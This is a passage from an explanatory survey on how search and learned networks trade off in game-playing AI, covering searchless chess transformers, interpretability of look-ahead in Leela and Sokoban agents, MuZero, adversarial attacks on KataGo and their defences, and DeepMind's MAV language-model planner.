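Ruoss and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days. The largest network trained on them has 270 million parameters in 16 layers.

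They compared three training targets, each of which leads to a different way of choosing a move.

1. Action-value. The network takes a position together with one legal move and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest prediction.
2. State-value. The network takes a position alone and predicts how likely the player to move is to win. The program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value.
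3. Behavioral cloning. The network takes a position and predicts which move Stockfish rated highest. It scores all moves at once, as AlphaGo's policy network does, so one evaluation is enough.

The action-value network needs one evaluation per legal move because it scores only the move given in its input. Its input doesn't include the position after that move, so the network has to compute the move's effects internally. The state-value player evaluates the positions that its legal moves lead to, so strictly speaking it searches one move deep. The transformer that reached 2,895 uses action-values.

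When networks with 9 million parameters learned from the same one million games, the action-value player was 492 Elo points stronger than behavioral cloning, and the state-value player was 257 points stronger. Most of the action-value player's advantage came from having more data, since each position supplies an estimate for every legal move. When all three networks learned from 40 million examples, the two value players were about equally strong, roughly 250 points above behavioral cloning.

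Behavioral cloning trains the network only on which move is best. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. AlphaZero's policy already learns from such a distribution, the share of search visits each move received, although in Hex, training on these shares gained only about 50 points over training on the single best move.

Training the small network on labels from longer Stockfish searches made little difference. It solved 84.0% of a set of chess puzzles with labels from 50-millisecond searches and 83.3% with labels from half-second searches. At that size, the network's capacity, rather than the quality of Stockfish's searches, apparently limited its performance.

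### The rating against people and against programs

Against other programs on Lichess, the same 270-million-parameter network had a rating of only 2,299, almost 600 points lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Programs play on in lost positions where people tend to resign, which gives the network a chance to spoil its win. People and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more reliably than people do. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that the network lost most of its games against programs because of a single tactical blunder in each. Tian and Zhu's Go network had the same tactical weakness.

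The player also used some search. Stockfish's estimates give every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, so the network can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switches between winning plans until the position is no longer won. When its five best moves all have a predicted winning chance above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. This affects only positions that are already won, but converting them is part of playing strength.

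### What search adds in chess

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. It included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. The first version plays the move that the policy ranks highest. The second tries every legal move and plays the one that the value network rates highest. The third runs the usual search with 400 simulations.

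| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

On the same scale, the transformer is rated 2,299. Stockfish is rated 2,711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, as in the training data, and 2,935 with 1.5 seconds for the whole position.

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's, which correspond to expected scores of 0.98 and 0.96 for the searching version. The middle column helps separate the value network's contribution from that of deeper search, which the AlphaGo Zero comparison couldn't do because switching search off also switched off the value network. In chess, using the value network to look one move ahead gains 215 points over AlphaZero's policy and 126 over Leela's, and full search gains another 478 and 440. If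 Go is similar, most of AlphaGo Zero's gap also comes from looking further ahead. This split is approximate because the player that uses the value network ignores the policy.

The two Stockfish ratings show that how time is divided among moves matters, as well as the total. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so both versions spend about 1.5 seconds on it. One version gives every move the same time. The other divides the time according to the search, and it is rated 224 points higher.

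Search is also a time-efficient way to gain strength. On one type of chip, the transformer takes about 57 milliseconds per move and Leela's policy network about 4, for nearly the same rating. Leela with 400 simulations takes about 116 milliseconds, twice as long as the transformer, and is rated 559 points higher than it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, since its designers used a general-purpose architecture and didn't try to make it fast.

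### Why the gap in Go looks larger

AlphaGo Zero's search added 2,130 Elo points, over three times as much as search adds in this tournament. The two figures are a poor comparison of how much search matters in each game, because AlphaGo Zero probably used 10,000 to 20,000 simulations per move and the chess programs used 400. Draws also narrow the rating gaps in chess, and DeepMind's small pool of related programs may have inflated those in Go.

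The chess ratings are uncertain too. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, list AlphaZero's policy network at 1,620 and its value network at 1,853. They took these ratings from Ruoss and colleagues, presumably from an earlier version of that paper. Both versions fix the transformer's rating at 2,299, but the ratings of the two AlphaZero networks changed by about 150 points between versions.

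KataGo gained about 1,762 points in Go from only 512 playouts, far more than AlphaZero or Leela gains in chess from 400 simulations. The difference in search size can't explain the whole contrast, but draws and the choice of opponents might explain much of the rest. Search can also produce large gains in chess when it is large enough, as in the low-budget program that used 100,000 simulations.

### A stronger policy for less computation

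Monroe and Chalmers, who have trained networks for Leela, built a 243-million-parameter transformer specifically for chess. Its policy reached a rating of 2,347 with one evaluation per move and won about 57% of the points against the 270-million-parameter transformer. Its value network, used to evaluate positions one move ahead, reached 2,385.

The policy needs about 30 times less computation per move than the older transformer, mostly because it runs its network only once to choose a move. The older action-value player runs its network once for each legal move, and Monroe and Chalmers assume 20 legal moves in an average position. A single evaluation of the new network takes only about 1.7 times less computation.

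The new design lets the network learn how every pair of squares is related. This helps in chess because a bishop's square may have more to do with a distant square on the same diagonal than with its neighbor. In tests on a network of 6 million parameters, the design raised the policy's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over a simpler scheme, a slightly larger gain than doubling the network's size would have given.

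Looking one move ahead with the value network gains only 38 rating points over this policy, compared with 126 for Leela's older network and 215 for AlphaZero's. Perhaps a better policy already captures most of what a one-move search would find. But the ratings come from different matches, and the networks differ in much more than the quality of their policies.

In one game, a network evaluated a position more accurately than a large search did. Leela, playing Stockfish from a losing position, built a fortress, an arrangement that the stronger side can't break down. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its win as almost certain, and its evaluation stayed that way for more than 100 moves. The new network assigned a probability of 93% to the only drawing move and 76% to a draw. More search can't remove an error that all the evaluations share. Monroe and Chalmers picked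 this position as an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Positions unlike the training data

A search starts from the current position, but a network relies on what it learned from other positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how much this matters in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter network by behavioral cloning on the Stockfish data, after removing positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. Then they tested it on such positions and on variants of chess. The network had to produce legal moves without a list to choose from.

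The network had learned the rules well. All its moves were legal on familiar kinds of positions, 99.6% were legal on puzzles of a kind removed from its training data, and 90.2% were legal on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. Its ability to find good moves carried over less reliably. It solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 58.8% of the familiar ones, but it found Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time on the boards with extra knights.

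In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Mészáros and colleagues played their network against five weakened levels of Stockfish. The network was 115 points stronger than level 2 in standard chess but 124 points weaker in Chess960. Stockfish follows the same procedure in both games, so the shuffling presumably doesn't weaken it much.

On Lichess, by contrast, the network's ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents lose strength too because they also rely on memorized openings. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, which played mostly against programs, was rated 2,054 in standard chess but only 1,539 in Chess960.

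This agrees with Jones's explanation of the trade between training and search in Hex, since a network loses some of its advantage when the distribution of positions changes. However, the two networks tested here are much weaker than the best networks that play without search, and those stronger networks may cope better with unfamiliar positions.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A program without explicit search could still look ahead inside its network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined a Leela policy network that appears to be the one Ruoss and colleagues rated at 2,292. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter what the network has stored about one square and see how its choice of move changes.

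In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. Information the network stores at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move if it looks ahead to the checkmate, but should not matter much if it chose the move just because it resembled other good sacrifices. They tested these two explanations in three steps.

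1. They changed one detail of the position, such as a single piece, so that Leela's evaluation of the correct move changed a lot but a weaker network hardly reacted. This was meant to isolate what Leela understood beyond simple patterns.
2. They ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
3. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, that is, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other moves.

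In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

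Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the strength of this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar connections, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other connections follow how a particular piece moves. When they cut the connections that would show what the piece could do after the player's second move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.

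Finally, a simple classifier predicted the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a network with random parameters. This result shows that the activations contain information about that move, but the evidence that the network uses the information comes from the interventions.

This evidence comes from positions in which look-ahead was especially likely. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far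 it looks ahead varies greatly from position to position.

The number of layers limits how many steps a network can compute in sequence, so a deeper network might carry out more steps of something like a search. Ruoss and colleagues tested different depths while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Increasing the depth from 8 to 16 layers raised puzzle accuracy from 79.5% to 81.3%, but with 32 layers it fell back to 79.5%.

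### Solutions that the network finds and rejects

A network can find the right line internally and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, skipped the later layers of the same Leela network to see which move it would play if it stopped early. Its rating rises from 1,082 after the eleventh layer to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the last. Yet in thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the correct move first and the last layer replaces it with another.

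Most of the rejected solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on 8,648 of these puzzles and found much the same signs of it as in puzzles the network solves. They then shifted the network's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This suggests that a learned preference for safe moves, which may be right in most positions, had led the network to reject the solutions.

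The network's preference in these positions conflicts with its training targets. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates these targets, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Leela also solves these puzzles with enough search during play. A one-move search might be enough for most of them, since in 97% the value output rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. This probably helps explain why Leela's value player solves 95.9% of the puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' collection, while its policy solves only 88.6%.

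### Planning without a search program in Sokoban

Leela's network learned from a search program, so it may have learned to look ahead just by imitating the search. Agents that play Sokoban did not learn from a search program. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a type of agent that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent learns by trial and error, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. Its network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its activations back into itself, and it makes three such passes before each move.

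Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The agent extends several of these paths at a time, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, it starts with a short route, finds it blocked, and replaces it with a longer one.

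To check that these paths guide the agent, the researchers changed the activations that represent the paths and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan. This is causal evidence, as in Leela's network, but for whole plans rather than the square of one future move.

The agent also plays better when it gets extra passes before it acts, as Taufeeque and colleagues had reported for agents of this type. This benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the internal plans. A recurrent network can therefore run for longer before choosing a move, without a separate search program, while Leela's network always stops after 15 layers. Bush and colleagues note that in Sokoban such agents outperform MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that runs an explicit search.

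### Is deliberation dispensable?

The chess results support the narrower claim that a program can play at grandmaster level in blitz without explicit search during the game. At least in Leela's case, the network apparently still does some look-ahead internally, and the training data came from a great deal of search. The transformer learned from 15.3 billion Stockfish searches. Monroe and Chalmers trained their network on 500 million self-play games in which an older network had searched 600 nodes per move. At about 200 positions per game, the total is about 60 trillion nodes.

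Amortization reduces the compute needed for each later move, but the searches have to be run first. Labeling the Stockfish data took as much engine time as playing about 530 million moves at 1.5 seconds each. The transformer would have to play more moves than that before it saved engine time overall, even without counting the compute used to train it.

Ruoss and colleagues think that a network trained to imitate an engine is unlikely to play much better than that engine. AlphaZero's method avoids this limit only because search keeps choosing better moves than the network would alone.

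The transformer is also 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its data, which gives it an expected score of about 0.09 against that version. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unclear whether more scale would close this gap or new ideas are needed.

The case for scale is that larger networks have played better so far. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters gained 234 points, or about 60 per doubling, and the last doubling to 270 million gained 40. At 40 to 60 points per doubling, closing the gap would take 7 to 10 more doublings, to roughly 30 to 340 billion parameters, which is in the range of large language models. This extrapolation rests on three networks. A much larger network would probably also need more data, since large networks in smaller tests overfitted when they had too few games. Better designs could reduce the size needed, as Monroe and Chalmers found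 with their way of relating squares.

A network that matched today's Stockfish without search could also be used to guide a search. Leela's raw policy is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, yet it gains only 127 points less from 400 simulations. If that pattern continued, a raw network could overtake every current program and still lose most of its games to the same network with search. Two programs are too few to establish a pattern, however, and the gain from search would eventually have to shrink as play approached perfection.

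## Games where more search helps little

In Go, Hex and chess, a larger search during play usually makes a program much stronger. In most Atari video games it adds little, partly because the program has to plan with a learned model of the game. More search is also a weak defense against an attack that beats KataGo, the open-source Go program, because KataGo's value network misevaluates one kind of position and its search relies on those evaluations.

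### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses a simulator that follows the rules of the game. For each move the search tries, the simulator works out the resulting position, the legal replies and whether the game is over. Programs that play video games or control robots often have no such simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a three-part neural network and learns to play without being given the rules.

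1. The representation function turns recent board positions or screen images into a hidden state, a set of numbers that stands for the current situation.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward, such as points scored.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

The search grows a tree much as AlphaZero's does, but it uses the dynamics function instead of the rules to produce each new node. Inside the tree, nothing checks whether a move is legal or whether the game has ended, so the search can continue past the end of the game. The network has to learn to give illegal moves a low probability and to keep predicting the same value once a game is over.

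DeepMind trained the three parts together. From a recorded position, the model predicts five steps ahead along the actions the program took. Training moves the predicted rewards closer to the rewards received, the predicted values closer to the later results, and the predicted policies closer to the search's visit proportions. The hidden state only has to contain what the search needs, not enough information to redraw the screen or the board.

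MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go, with 800 simulations per move. Its median score across 57 Atari games, with 50 simulations per search, was 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. It beat R2D2, the best earlier program, in 42 of the 57 games. R2D2 uses neither search nor a model of the game.

Longer searches had very different effects in the two kinds of game. DeepMind trained the Go network with searches of about 0.1 seconds, then tested it with searches of up to 10 seconds. Its strength kept rising and matched that of AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. A learned model can therefore support searches a hundred times longer than those it was trained with.

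In Atari, the average score rose slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off, and fell slightly with much longer searches. Choosing actions directly from the policy, without search, also worked well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that the policy had already learned most of what search could add.

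Search still mattered a great deal while MuZero was learning Ms. Pacman, one of these Atari games. A similar network that DeepMind trained without search learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. MuZero learned an effective policy with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 possible actions, and scored much higher when trained with more.

### Search in training and search in play

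AlphaGo Zero's ratings show what search adds during play, but not how much of the raw network's strength came from search in training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by switching parts of MuZero's search on and off. MuZero uses search for three purposes:

- to produce the targets that the network learns from,
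- to choose actions during training, which determines what situations the network sees,
- to choose actions after training.

The simplest version looked only one step ahead to produce its targets and always acted directly from its policy. Other versions added full search for one or more of the three purposes. Hamrick and colleagues trained each version on eight tasks: Go on a 9×9 board, Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. These three were Acrobot (swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright), Cheetah (making an animal run) and Humanoid (making a human figure stand up).

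In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full MuZero. The first three score columns are for versions that used no search after training. The last column shows how much search during play adds to the score of the version that used search for both purposes in training.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Search for both | Added by search in play |
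|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 9.7 |

The simplest version had a median score of 46.7. Search in training raised the median by 43.6 points and search in play by another 9.7, so about four fifths of the improvement came from search in training. Search in play contributed over 40 points in Acrobot and Go, but no more than about 12 in any other task. In Go, search raised the win rate against Pachi from 40% to 72%, or about 230 Elo points.

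The split between the benefit of search in training and the benefit of search in play also depends on which is added first. Hamrick and colleagues measured search in play only on networks that had already learned from search. They didn't test it on networks trained without deep search, which might have gained more from it because they would have had more mistakes left to correct.

### Why more simulations did not help

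Hamrick and colleagues also gave the trained programs up to 625 simulations per action in every task except Go, though most had trained with 50 or fewer. Scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban and fell in Minipacman. The median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations than with the usual number.

A further experiment tested whether the learned model was to blame by letting the search use the real game instead. More simulations then helped in every task except Hero, but the median gain over the usual program was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, although part of that gain may come from information that a player doesn't have, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Model errors therefore explain why long searches did harm, but not why the benefit of search was so small to begin with.

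Another test replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before it goes deeper. This search ignores the policy and picks the action that leads to the highest value. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the real game. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, a player that used five simulations to try each action once did far worse than the policy alone.

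The likely cause is unreliable value estimates. The network gets little training on situations that follow actions its policy avoids, so its value estimates for them are unreliable. Picking the highest of several unreliable estimates favors the ones that are too high. In chess, by contrast, the same kind of one-move search made AlphaZero and Leela stronger than their policies alone. This problem affects MCTS less because the policy directs most simulations to familiar situations.

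Search also only partly made up for a lack of training. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman players on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the real game instead helped more, especially for players that had seen few mazes, but their scores still leveled off well below those of a player trained on the new kind of maze.

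### The cyclic attack on KataGo

KataGo searches with the real rules of Go, so it has no model errors, but it still depends on its value network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an attacker solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

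The attack relies on the rule that a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chance is above 99%. That estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when the ring can no longer escape.

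The attacker beats KataGo but is a weak Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats the best professionals, who would beat those amateurs, so the results form a cycle. Elo ratings can't represent such a cycle. The Elo column in the table is only another way to express the odds in each match.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
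| none | 1,000 | 100% | – |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 620 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 260 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 160 |

More search clearly helps KataGo against the attacker. The attacker's win rate at 10 million simulations comes from only 50 games and could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 84% is well below its 97.3% at 4,096 simulations. That increase in search takes about 11 doublings, however, and each reduces the attacker's lead by only about 40 Elo points. Against ordinary opponents, KataGo gained about 240 Elo points per doubling between 8 and 512 playouts, though those gains would probably also shrink in much larger searches.

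If the trend continued, KataGo would need four more doublings, from 10 million to about 160 million simulations per move, to win half its games. Running 10 million simulations takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

A person can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games on the KGS server against another user's highly ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage so large that a professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another Go program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

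### Errors within and beyond the search's reach

Suppose KataGo runs 1,000 simulations through a move that ignores the threat to its ring. If the value network rates every position at +0.98, the average is +0.98, however many positions the search examines. If 10 of the simulations reach the capture and return −1, the average falls only to +0.96, which still means a 98% chance of winning. Once enough simulations reach the capture, the search begins to choose it for the opponent, and the average can drop quickly. This probably explains why KataGo's estimate changes so late and so suddenly.

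Search corrects a network's error if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly within its budget, but not if the error affects every position it reaches. Search could correct most of Leela's wrongly rejected sacrifices in chess, because its value output usually rated the right move correctly once it was on the board. Stockfish misjudged the fortress at every position it examined, so searching longer didn't help.

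An earlier attack on KataGo by the same team shows that a little search can correct an error whose consequences are only a few moves away. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games. When KataGo used only 8 simulations per move, the attacker's usual version won just 15%, presumably because the loss was only two passes away. A version that used more compute to simulate KataGo's own search still won 88%.

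In principle, KataGo could also remove the error about rings by searching long enough, because every line of play eventually ends and the rules, rather than the network, determine the result. MuZero lacks this safeguard because it uses its network's predictions even at the end of a game. An unlimited search in MuZero would find the best plan according to its model, which may not be the best plan in the real game. A language model has a similar problem when it searches for answers with an unreliable verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct.

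### Defenses against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

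Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses and trained new attackers against each.

- The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had continued for at least twice as long.
- The second was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.
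- The third was a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from the convolutional ones that KataGo and most other Go programs use.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
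| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and plans to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The gift attack loses more of its effectiveness at high numbers of simulations than the ring attacks do.

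The two defenses that trained KataGo on attacks largely stopped those particular attacks, but none of the three defenses held up against newly trained attackers. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo. People see the various rings as much alike and find them about equally easy to defend against. The networks apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes all rings vulnerable.

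More search almost stopped that separately trained attacker, cutting its win rate from 81% to 4% as KataGo went from 512 to 4,096 simulations. KataGo gained about 270 Elo points per doubling, similar to its gain against ordinary opponents and over six times its gain against the original attack. The extra training may have left errors that a moderately larger search can expose. Yet the attacker from the last round, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations, so training and search together protect KataGo against only some ring attacks.

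Convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause, because a transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained only on its own games also lost to ring attacks. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, which might fail for large rings.

They suspect that self-play is the cause instead. In AlphaGo Zero's training loop, game results can correct the value network only if the games include both the mistake and its punishment. When both players overrate the same rings, neither has much reason to attack one. The search that produces the training targets uses the same value network, so it will rarely find the attack either. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a wider range of opponents, or finding new attacks with less computation. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as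 training the defenders.

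## Language models playing board games with search

Nearly all the players discussed so far are networks built for games. Game playing is closer to reasoning in text when the player is a language model. The model can guide a search program as any policy does, or it can write out the lines of play it considers and then choose a move. Google DeepMind tried both methods with a transformer trained only on games, and both made it stronger. General-purpose language models also play better when they reason at length, but by most measurements they are still far weaker than small chess networks that don't search.

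### A transformer that keeps track of the board

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained MAV (multi-action-value), a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. MAV has the architecture of DeepMind's Gemini language models and works entirely in text, but it can't hold a conversation because all of its training text described games.

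Each training example begins with commands that set the task, followed by a position written out square by square. Depending on the commands, the model has to do one or more of these things:

- write the position that results from a given move,
- list some or all of the legal moves, each with its chance of winning,
- give the result if the game is over,
- name the move that a game engine chose.

The chess data contained 54.3 billion move values, over three times as many as Ruoss and colleagues used to train their chess transformer. Stockfish had searched from most of the positions in the data for one second each, examining several hundred thousand positions per second.

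For each move, MAV assigns probabilities to 64 ranges of winning chances. The program can use either the most probable range or the average. Using the average adds 50 Elo points in chess, because it distinguishes between moves that will all probably draw but offer different chances of a win.

Without search, MAV is about as strong as the older transformer, but it plays complete games without outside help and chooses each move in a single call. Its chosen move was legal in 99.9% of puzzle positions and 99.6% of randomly generated positions that would never arise in normal play. General language models often make illegal moves or lose track of the board, but these results suggest that such errors hardly affect the MAV experiments.

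### External search

In external search, an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls MAV at most once per simulation. The program sends MAV a position from the tree and a move. MAV writes the new position and lists its legal moves with their values, and the highest of these becomes the new position's value.

The priors also come from these values. The five best moves share 95% of the probability in proportion to e^(v/0.1), where v is the chance of winning, so a move with a chance ten percentage points lower gets a share about 2.7 times smaller. All legal moves share the remaining 5% equally. With 30 legal moves, a move outside the top five has a prior of about 0.0017, and even a search with 2,000 simulations will probably seldom try it. Search can therefore correct MAV's ranking of the top five moves, but it has little chance of finding a good move that MAV ranks lower.

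MuZero also searches with a learned model of the game, but its hidden states are numbers. MAV writes each position as text, so a program can check the format. If the format is wrong, the program gives the position a value of minus infinity, so the search avoids it. This check would miss a misplaced piece in a correctly formatted position, although such errors were rare in the chess tests. In Hex, MAV had not learned to update positions well enough, so a game program supplied the rules.

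The table gives the results for chess. Its last rating column shows the tournament ratings converted to the blitz scale of the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rank chess engines.

| Simulations per move | Tournament rating | Gain over no search | Estimated engine-list rating | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,367 | – | 2,923 | not stated |
| 100 | 1,435 | 68 | 2,988 | 40 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 175 | 3,088 | 114 |
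| 500 | 1,592 | 225 | 3,131 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 266 | 3,157 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 340 | 3,209 | 729 |

With 2,000 simulations, the program would score about 88% against the same model without search. The estimated ratings are rough, because a program that takes 40 seconds to 12 minutes per move can't play blitz. Stockfish at its highest setting, with two seconds per move, was still rated 283 points above the program with its largest search.

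The first 100 simulations add only 68 points, while each of the next roughly four doublings adds about 63. The slow start may be partly due to running evaluations in batches of 16 for speed, which gives a 100-simulation search only about six rounds in which to use earlier results. Schultz and colleagues found that the search always played better with smaller batches.

Search also adds less here than in the chess tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, where AlphaZero and Leela each gained more than 400 points over their value networks from 400 simulations. MAV gained 225 points from 500 simulations. MAV learned to predict the outcome of long Stockfish searches, so its values already contain much of what a short search would find. Differences between the tournaments may also explain some of the gap.

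Search helped at least as much in the other games as in chess. Schultz and colleagues tested MAV without search in Connect Four and Hex only with most-probable-range scoring, so a fair comparison should use that version as the baseline in every game. Over that baseline, search with 500 simulations gained 275 points in chess, 293 in Chess960, 335 in Hex and 347 in Connect Four. These gains include any effect of scoring by the average instead of the most probable range.

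### Internal search

In internal search, the model writes a search tree as text in a single response and then gives its move, with no outside program controlling the search.

Suppose a language model first estimates a 60% chance of winning for move A and 55% for move B. It then writes out the position after A and finds a reply by the opponent that leaves only a 40% chance. After B, the opponent's best reply leaves 52%. The model compares these lower estimates and plays B. This procedure is called minimax because each player picks the move that is best for them and worst for the opponent.

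To teach MAV this procedure, Schultz and colleagues built trees of positions with Stockfish's evaluations and wrote them out as text. They then trained MAV further on a mixture of 40% search trees and 60% ordinary examples. The prompt sets how many moves the model considers in each position and how many moves ahead it looks.

Playing strength rose as the trees grew and the responses became longer. The largest trees in this test were four moves wide and two moves deep, or 21 positions including the first, while external search used at least 100 simulations. The model produced the requested tree shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. In one of the paper's examples, its first choice was a move to d6, but searching one step further along its top three moves led it to the only winning move, a capture on g6.

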